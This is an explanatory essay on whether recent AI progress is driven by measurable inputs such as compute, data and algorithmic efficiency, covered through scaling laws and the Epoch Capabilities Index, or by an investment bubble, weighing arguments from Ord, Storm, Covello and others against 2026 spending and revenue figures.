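# Is AI Progress Driven by Measured Inputs or by an Investment Boom?

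## What the question asks, and the quantities involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write prose, computer code and mathematical proofs have improved quickly since about 2020. Over the same period, the companies that build them have bought far more computing power, gathered more data and spent more on research, and investors have put very large sums into those companies and their suppliers. One account holds that engineers get better machines by adding more of certain measurable inputs. It likens AI to the microchip industry under Moore's law, the observation that computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades. Another account treats the field as an investment boom, in which share prices and spending have risen further than the products' future earnings will justify.

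Arguments between the two camps tend to mix three questions. Do the growing inputs explain why AI systems got better? Do shares, data centres and other AI assets cost more than their future earnings can justify? If their prices fell, would AI systems improve more slowly? The first question requires only technical knowledge and the second only financial knowledge, but the third requires both, because the answer depends on how much of the improvement came from things that money buys.

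### Working technology and overpriced shares

In a bubble, asset prices stay well above what the assets' future cash flows can justify because buyers expect to sell at a still higher price. Those cash flows depend on competition and costs as well as on whether the product works, and an investor's return also depends on the purchase price. Asset prices can therefore be high or low whether the technology is good or weak.

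In 2000 the internet worked, but internet shares were overpriced. After the shares collapsed, the number of people using the internet kept growing. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) mentions the dot-com crash alongside the Dutch tulip mania of 1636–37. The tulip mania is the extreme case of a high price for an asset with little practical use, since bulbs were no more useful in 1637 than in 1635.

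Cheap shares in a working technology are harder to identify while events are still unfolding. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, may have been an example on 4 December 2026. Its shares traded at $137.87 that afternoon, which was less than ten times expected earnings, according to market reports cited in *Nvidia Aktie stürzt über 8 Prozent ab* (2026). That price was low if Nvidia achieves those earnings, but not if chip orders fall sharply first.

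A weak technology can also be priced too low. Suppose a firm sells a mediocre transcription program that will bring in $10 million of profit a year for four more years, until its customers leave. If disappointed shareholders sell the whole firm for $15 million, the buyer will collect $40 million in profit despite the program's poor quality.

### From money to models and back

Investment and technical progress reinforce each other. Companies use investment to buy chips and the data centres that house them. Researchers use the chips to run experiments and then to train models, the programs at the core of an AI system. Customers pay to use the models, and each better model raises expectations of what the next one will earn, which brings in the next round of investment.

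OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on AI. Hyperscalers, very large cloud companies that rent computing power to others, build much of the computing capacity. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in the latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, which draws on company filings. Only Microsoft covered its spending with operating cash. The others drew on reserves or raised money, so the spending now depends partly on what lenders and shareholders believe about the future.

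Those beliefs can change without any change in the models. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026), Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% on 4 December after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets. Another report that day said Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from OpenAI's figures.

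In some deals the loop is even shorter, because a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. The European Central Bank has warned that such circular links make the industry's debts less transparent, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (November 2026).

The same loop can also slow progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that companies may sharply cut their spending if it fails to produce revenue. The growth in computing power behind recent advances would then slow substantially, and further gains would have to come mostly from better methods. The slowdown would take time to appear. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so chips ordered before a downturn may start work during it.

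### The quantities

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The largest training run on Epoch AI's public list, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The word can also mean the capacity of chips to do calculations in future. Compute per frontier training run has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, while the total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

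*Data* means the text, images and other examples from which a model learns. Bengio and colleagues report that training sets have grown by an average factor of 2.5 a year and now hold trillions of data points. These figures don't measure the quality of the data, which developers work hard to improve by filtering out bad material and writing better material.

*Algorithmic efficiency* rises as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. If a developer needed 100 units of compute to reach some score last year and needs 25 this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, so if the developer also has five times as much physical compute, its effective compute has risen twentyfold. The rate of efficiency improvement is not well known. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two to six times a year. In *The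 least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that the rate is about ten times a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that it lies between two and fifty. He adds that the name may be misleading because most of the gain could come from better data rather than better algorithms.

*Capability scores* summarise how well models do on tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard test sets, and gives more weight to those that best separate strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers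 can tune a model to the tests, in which case its score overstates its ability.

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% above a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. PYMNTS gives a higher quarterly total because it includes Oracle. Capex is only a loose measure of AI investment because it also covers assets such as Amazon's warehouses.

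*Revenue* is what customers pay, before costs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, but still made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Growth was slower than in the previous quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). News reports often scale a recent figure up to a full year and call the result a run rate. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, but the company had booked only $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year. Both figures are correct, but mistaking the run rate for revenue already booked would roughly double the actual total.

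*Share prices* reflect what investors will pay for a claim on future profits, and they are a poor gauge of technical progress. At $137.87, Nvidia's shares stood more than 43% below their record. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* reports that the company gained nearly $1 trillion in market value in one day when it reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 23 November 2026, eleven days after he had stepped down. Two days later much of that gain had gone, though the chips did the same number of calculations per second throughout. Bomey (2026), in *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades*, noted that AI shares were falling despite signs of a strong economy.

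### Doubling times and logarithms

Quantities that multiply by a steady factor each year are easier to compare as doubling times. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so the doubling time is the number of months *t* for which 5 raised to the power *t*/12 equals 2:

*t* = 12 × log 2 / log 5 = 12 × 0.301 / 0.699 ≈ 5.2 months.

Chip capacity, growing 2.5 times a year, doubles about every nine months. Because growth compounds, five years of fivefold annual growth multiplies the starting amount by 3,125, compared with about 98 for 2.5-fold growth.

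The logarithm in that formula turns multiplication into addition, so multiplying a number of any size by ten adds exactly one to its base-10 logarithm. Epoch AI therefore also states the growth of training compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If a capability score rises with the logarithm of compute, as many researchers believe it roughly does, then every fivefold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. This logarithmic growth is expensive because a developer must keep multiplying its compute to raise the score at a steady rate.

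The cost of training a frontier model has risen about 3.5-fold a year, even though a dollar has bought about 49% more computing each year since 2023. Bengio and colleagues put the compute for a current frontier run at about $500 million. Two more years of 3.5-fold growth would raise that to about $6 billion, which is within the $1–10 billion they give for the next generation. Training runs this expensive need investors, so the state of the market can affect whether the trend continues.

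AI progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, so either description needs a unit. The ECI frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that the evaluation group METR measures. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the correspondence between ECI points and time horizon still held, 14 points a year would mean that the time horizon grew about sevenfold each year.

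### Where a model uses compute

A developer spends compute on a model at three stages, and a total that lumps them together hides a good deal.

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts its internal connections slightly whenever it predicts badly. A language model's task is to predict the next piece of text, and the pretraining loss measures the size of its errors. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Larger models and larger datasets both make pretraining more expensive, and the developer pays for all of it before any customer pays for the model.

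Later training, or post-training, adapts the model for particular uses. Its most important form at present is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task and the training procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. People can judge the attempts, or a program can if the task allows automatic checking, as some mathematics and coding problems do. Much of the compute goes on generating the attempts, and good tasks can run short before chips do. This stage used to be a small addition to pretraining, but it no longer has to be. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 and still beat it on a range of benchmarks. According to one of the newsletters collected in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this was because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

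The remaining stage is *inference*, the running of a finished model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more compute per question. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model went through a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before settling on the beans. Every question a user asks requires this extra compute, but inference also brings in revenue. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, the small unit of text or other data that a model processes.

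The usual headline number, the fivefold annual growth in training compute, describes only a small share of the compute that developers buy. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on R&D compute, which covers training and experiments, and $2.7 billion on inference. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI put R&D compute at around $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data and other research.

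### Why two rising curves do not settle the matter

Training compute and capability scores have both risen over time, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other. Scores rise by 14 ECI points a year and training compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which works out to 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. But the capacity of chips sold each quarter has also grown steadily, by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and the same division gives 35 points for every tenfold increase in that capacity. Any two quantities that grow smoothly over the same years will give a ratio like this, whether or not either affects the other.

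More compute could make models more capable, but capable models could equally lead to more compute by attracting the money that buys chips. The loop described above implies that both happen at once. Data and methods also improved over the same period, so compute contributed less to progress than a simple plot suggests. Ho writes that these effects are hard to separate afterwards because companies often do not publish how much compute they used, and models saturate each benchmark before it can show a long trend. His own earlier estimate assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, an assumption he now calls clearly false.

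AI progress may not divide cleanly between better methods and more compute. In one experiment that Ho discusses, researchers compared the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which most current models use. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Because the better method's advantage grew with compute, there is no single answer to which of the two deserves the credit. The runs were tiny by commercial standards, and the pattern might not hold at the frontier.

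Cases in which the curves diverge are more informative. GPT-5 was one, and Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. This is evidence against the view that only the size of the training run matters, but not against a broader view that includes data, methods and the compute used for experiments. The market falls of late 2026 may eventually provide a similar test for investment. Researchers can test the effect of compute more directly by training a series of models that differ only in size, data or compute and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the models' errors.

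## The view that measured inputs drive AI progress

Scaling laws are the technical core of a wider claim that AI systems improve mainly because developers train them with more compute and data, and that both inputs grow at rates people can measure and cautiously project. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hold strong versions of this view, while Epoch AI's researchers hold a more guarded one.

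### Where the idea comes from

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay. He saw the same pattern across seventy years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which improved for a while and then stalled. Other researchers used general methods, mainly search and learning, that could use any amount of computation. As computing became cheaper, the general methods won. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers wanted their insight into chess or language to matter more.

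The essay interprets history, and a critic can point out that people had to invent the general methods too. But it still shapes how people at the AI companies think. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the company's Alex Albert predicted that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too", as quoted in the newsletter review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic had tested the model on a simulated two-armed robot and reported that this general-purpose model beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots.

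Amodei traces his version of this view to a note he wrote in 2017, which he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. It holds that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic factors, chiefly compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training and a training goal that can keep improving even a very strong model. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, he illustrated the idea with hypothetical figures. A model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He expects each tenfold increase in spending to bring about the same amount of improvement.

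In an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki argues that a good predictor of text is also a good compressor, since text that the model expects takes little space to store. In Pachocki's view, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. OpenAI has therefore mainly tracked pretraining loss on data kept out of training for years. This loss has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the company's recent models.

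Epoch AI's researchers write more cautiously in their 2025 impact report that exponentially larger inputs "can lead to large advances in performance". They had extrapolated the growth of compute, electrical power and data to 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome the bottlenecks. Google DeepMind, which is scaling up its own models, commissioned that work.

### The scaling laws, step by step

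Jared Kaplan and colleagues, a group at OpenAI that included Amodei, published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. They trained many transformers that differed in size, in the amount of text and in compute, and recorded each model's loss. When compute was the only limit, the loss followed a power law:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.050)

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which reduces it by 11%. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line, and Kaplan's group found such lines over as many as seven orders of magnitude. The group found similar laws for model size and data, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095 respectively.

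Training a transformer takes roughly six operations per token of text for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Developers could immediately use the laws to make this choice. Kaplan's group advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

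Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To check, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests. Epoch AI puts Chinchilla at about 111 and Gopher at 104 on the ECI, the combined benchmark score, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

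Hoffmann's group also fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because nobody can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited data.

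For Chinchilla, 70 billion raised to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. The data term is 0.163. Adding both terms to the floor gives a loss of about 1.94. Splitting ten times the compute evenly between *N* and *D* multiplies each by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
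| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.07 and the second by about 0.05. Together, this hundredfold increase halves the part of the loss above the floor, which is the only part training can remove, though the gains are tiny as a share of the whole loss.

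The constants are now mainly of historical interest. They do not fit the paper's advice to split extra compute evenly between model size and data very well, since putting the entire tenfold increase into data would give a slightly lower loss (1.859) than the even split (1.865). In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI read the data points off one of the paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which agree with the even split. With their constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97 and ten times the compute lowers it to 1.92, a gain about a quarter smaller than with the original constants.

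Developers have also moved away from the even split, because it minimises the cost of training but ignores the cost of running the model. A small model trained on far more text than the formula recommends costs more to train than a model of the same quality that follows the formula, but less to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The constants in the formula also vary with the dataset and the way text is divided into tokens, so nobody can use Hoffmann's numbers to forecast the loss of a 2026 model. The general pattern has lasted: loss falls smoothly towards a floor, and each further reduction takes more compute than the one before.

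### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

A formula that fits past models might still fail on a much larger one. OpenAI tested this with GPT-4 and described the test in the model's technical report of March 2023. It trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a curve of the form *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *L* is the loss, *C* is compute, *c* is the floor and *b* is negative, and extended the curve to GPT-4's planned compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without looking at its early results. GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data, was very close to the curve.

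This is much better evidence than two trends that rise together, because OpenAI set the compute itself and made the forecast in advance. It also explains why a company would commit a large sum to a single training run. But it is one success, which OpenAI chose to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation because the report gave neither the compute nor the model's size.

OpenAI also forecast one of GPT-4's abilities. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems. The forecast was good for most of the set, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

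### The trend in capability scores

Few benchmarks last long enough to track progress from GPT-4 to the present, so the ECI links different benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the ECI lists 41 component benchmarks. Epoch AI researchers and members of Google DeepMind's safety team developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which DeepMind funded.

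The method comes from educational testing. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

These letters are unrelated to the *C* and *D* of the scaling laws. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how sharply the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150, which is 4.6 points above both, should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

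A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the scores at once. It uses no release dates or compute figures, so the researchers did not build a steady rise into the index. They did, however, choose a scale on which equal steps in ECI multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers on a given test by equal factors. A gain of 14 points multiplies that ratio by about 19 on ARC-AGI and by 3 on WeirdML. Progress that follows a straight line in ECI would follow an S-shaped curve in percentage scores on either test.

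| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The scores come from several editions of the index, so small differences between them mean little. GPT-4, for example, scores 126.2 in a later edition.

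The rise since September 2024 has been steady. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between then and June 2026, and all of them lie within about 2.2 points of it. Some of that smoothness comes from the choice of models, since a series of records can only go up, but that choice alone would not have prevented a few big leaps with long pauses between them.

Claude Fable 5.2 may be a departure from the trend. The trend line gives about 168 for its release date, with a 90% range that reaches almost exactly to 174, which puts the model at the upper edge of the range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score "just one data point". Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September and 169 in November, after adopting a new statistical method, so re-scoring may account for part of the gap between Fable 5.2 and a line drawn from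 the September data.

From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning models gained only about 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 a year for reasoning models. This change is hard to explain by the size of training runs alone. If training compute grew fivefold a year in both periods, each tenfold increase went with only about 9 ECI points before reasoning models and 20 since. Pachocki or Amodei could answer that reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning also use compute. That is true, but someone first had to discover that using compute in these ways would improve models.

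### How fast the supply of computing grows

The supply of AI chips is still growing rapidly, but more slowly than it did at first. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and buyers may have been between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second.

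The leading companies' computing capacity has grown faster than the market's. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's electrical power figures that the company's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months. Raw computing capacity also understates the change, because newer chips are better suited to running models. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, rose 4.6-fold in a year when compute capacity rose 2.6-fold.

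In January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all 15 million worked together at 40% of that speed, they could repeat the training of Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's public list, in about a day. Nobody could link them all for one run, but training runs still have room to grow before they exhaust the world's chips.

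The inputs can't keep growing at their recent pace forever. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles each year. Growth in training compute eventually has to slow to the growth rate of the chip supply, unless the supply starts growing faster.

### The objection that the returns are poor

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scaling laws but views them less favorably. OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, roughly 70 times as much each time. Each model was clearly better than the last. But Ord observes that in most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take the need for such increases as a sign that the approach was going badly.

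Ord thinks the usual graphs hide how steeply the compute needed for each gain rises. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it showed accuracy on mathematics problems rising in a straight line with compute, but the compute axis was logarithmic. Kaplan's graphs have logarithmic scales on both axes, and their exponent of 0.050 means that a developer needs 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute to halve the loss. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as out of practical reach when the resources it requires grow with the 20th power of the quality they want. According to Ord, better algorithms reduce the compute needed at every level of performance, but they haven't made the amount needed rise less steeply as performance improves.

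The million-fold figure depends partly on the formula. Kaplan's law for compute has no floor, which implies that training could remove all of the loss. Under Hoffmann's formula, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable part. That is much less alarming, but the total loss can never halve under that formula, however much a developer spends. The returns still diminish, so Ord is right about the shape of the curve.

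Defenders of scaling reply that loss is the wrong measure of progress. It is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict; almost any language model can finish the phrase "the United States of". A better model improves the average only slightly because it does much better only in a few hard places, such as the key step of a proof. Small improvements also accumulate over long tasks. Suppose a model makes a mistake on one step in 100 and any mistake ruins the result. It will succeed at a 200-step task 13% of the time. A model that errs on one step in 200 will succeed 37% of the time, although a user would hardly notice the difference on any single step.

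Pachocki goes further and expects that as models approach the floor, smaller and smaller falls in loss will bring larger and larger gains in intelligence. This may be true, but he also says that nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's data, which makes the claim hard to test. If the loss curve flattens, he could conclude that models are near the floor and about to become much more intelligent, while a sceptic could conclude that the returns have ended. Deciding between these explanations would require separate measurements of what the models can do.

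Ord concedes that the spending can make sense. In 2020 a large company could have afforded to make training runs a thousand times larger, and a system that could do much of the world's work would repay enormous costs. If the money a model earns rises faster than its technical quality, investors may do well even while quality rises slowly with compute. Ord's objection shows that supporters of scaling should count the huge growth in data centres as a cost, and that progress per dollar is probably getting worse on most measures, but it doesn't show that scaling has failed.

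### What a scaling law does not predict

Pachocki accepts that a developer cannot tell from a forecast of loss which abilities a model will have. He writes that it was not clear beforehand that fluent conversation, useful step-by-step reasoning or original mathematics would appear at the levels of loss where they did. He expects more such changes as the loss falls further, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Reasoning is a particular problem for his measure, because letting a model write out its steps greatly increases what it can do without lowering its pretraining loss.

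Even the direction of change in a model's performance can surprise people. The GPT-4 report describes a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was good given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse. Someone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it got nearly every question right.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Apple, disputes the common belief that benchmark scores are too erratic to predict. The team kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and found that a simple power law linked the training budget directly to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. This weakens the objection that scaling laws describe only an abstract error rate. It helps less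 with forecasting new abilities, because the method needs an existing test and scores from smaller models to extrapolate from. Multiple-choice tests are also difficult to forecast, because a model's score depends on how it divides probability between the right answer and the particular wrong ones on offer, and two models with the same loss may divide it differently.

The laws also have no variable for time. Hoffmann's formula, for example, predicts loss from the numbers of parameters and tokens. To predict when a model will reach a given loss, a forecaster must also estimate how fast developers will increase their compute and data and improve their methods. The regular rise of the ECI therefore depends on how models respond to larger inputs, on researchers finding new ways to use those inputs, and on companies continuing to pay for them, so it is not the same kind of law as the one OpenAI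 used for GPT-4.

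## The view that AI investment is a bubble

Companies keep buying more compute because they and their lenders expect better models to earn the money back. Critics who call the boom a bubble think much of that money will be lost. Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, makes one of the fullest cases for this view in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025). Storm argues that the industry's strategy of adding ever more chips and data "must fail" and that the data-centre bubble will pop.

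He objects to the sums that companies spend on general-purpose language models, not to AI as a whole. He thinks that specialised tools, such as those for protein research, work well and will probably pay off because they need far less computing. In his account, customers will pay too little for general-purpose models, so the companies will have to borrow, and their chips will become outdated before they can repay the debt. He also expects that suppliers will fail to build the data centres on time, and that bigger models won't be enough better to make up for these problems. Meanwhile, he argues, the boom draws money away from manufacturing and other investment.

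### Storm's four bottlenecks

Storm cites a JP Morgan estimate that the AI industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on the investment planned through 2030. That is about $35 a month from every iPhone user. He also expects the cost of serving customers to keep rising. The cost of a million tokens fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025, but a typical business query grew from about 220 tokens in 2021 to 22,000 in 2025. On those figures, the cost of a query roughly doubled, from 0.4 to 0.9 cents. Storm expects cheap Chinese models to stop American companies from charging more.

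Some of Storm's arithmetic is wrong in ways that help his case. He puts 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at about 4 million subscribers, when it is 40 million. At $20 a month, they would pay $9.6 billion a year, about three times what he thinks OpenAI earns from paying ChatGPT users. He also treats JP Morgan's $650 billion target for the whole industry as a target for OpenAI alone.

Customers have since shown they will pay. Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026 is about a tenth of JP Morgan's figure, and Anthropic is only one company. Storm may still be right that revenue won't catch up with spending, because spending has grown quickly too.

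Storm's forecast about borrowing has held up better. *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by central banks, described a shift from operating cash to debt but judged the risks to financial stability moderate. By June, according to Shivam's *BIS flags AI spending boom as growing threat to global financial stability*, the BIS was warning that the five largest hyperscalers' spending commitments exceeded their earnings and free cash flow. But Storm predicts a debt crisis, and heavy borrowing is only a precondition for one. JP Morgan thought companies could probably cover about $700 billion of data-centre spending in 2026 from cash and high-grade bonds, but that the $1.4 trillion needed in 2030 would exceed what the markets could currently supply.

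Storm predicted that the time to build a very large data centre would grow from about two years to seven or more. He had good reason to expect delays, since one manufacturer was telling customers that gas turbines ordered in 2025 would arrive in 2030, and the cost of building a gas-fired power plant had tripled since 2022. But Epoch AI still puts the time for a one-gigawatt site at about two years. Storm's estimate of the labour needed is also too high. He notes that a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas employs 5,000 builders and concludes that building 100 gigawatts by 2030 would take 420,000. But if each site takes two years, each crew could work on two and a half sites by 2030, and about 170,000 builders would be enough.

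Politics may be a tighter limit than labour. Martin reports in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* that voters in several states backed measures to delay or restrict data centres in the November 2026 elections. She quotes Frank Flight, a strategist at Citadel Securities, who expects some projects to move to friendlier states, with delays and higher costs. Storm had this kind of regulatory obstacle in mind, but it is too recent to show up in building times.

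Storm's claim that scaling is "hitting a wall" has held up worst. He argues that language models only match patterns and that more computing power will bring only marginal gains. In the eleven months after his paper appeared, the best ECI score rose by about 19 points, faster than the earlier trend. Storm could reply that a benchmark score does not measure reliability, and he cites a test in which chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time. But customers often pay for tools that make mistakes. He also lists code generation among the specialised tools that work, although programmers now get much of their code from the general-purpose models he dismisses.

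### Spending ahead of revenue

Jim Covello, then head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, raised similar doubts in June 2024. Companies were planning to spend about $1 trillion on AI over the following years, and he asked what trillion-dollar problem it would solve. He argued that early internet retailers had undercut expensive shops from the start, whereas AI was an expensive way to do work that was often already cheap. He doubted that AI's costs would fall far while Nvidia had so little competition. He also thought investors might lose interest if important uses did not become clearer within 12 to 18 months.

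Covello was wrong about costs, at least per token, and companies now pay heavily for help with writing software. But the amount AI has to earn back has also grown. The capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 alone is nearly three-quarters of the total that worried him. Despite his concerns, Covello recommended keeping shares in the companies that supplied the infrastructure, because bubbles can take a long time to burst.

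Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and a co-author make a more moderate case than Storm. They expect AI to bring large economic benefits, but they worry about what they call a historically wide gap between the spending of hyperscalers and AI laboratories and the revenue anyone expects from it. In November 2026 they wrote that there was "some degree of bubble" in technology shares and bonds and that it was deflating.

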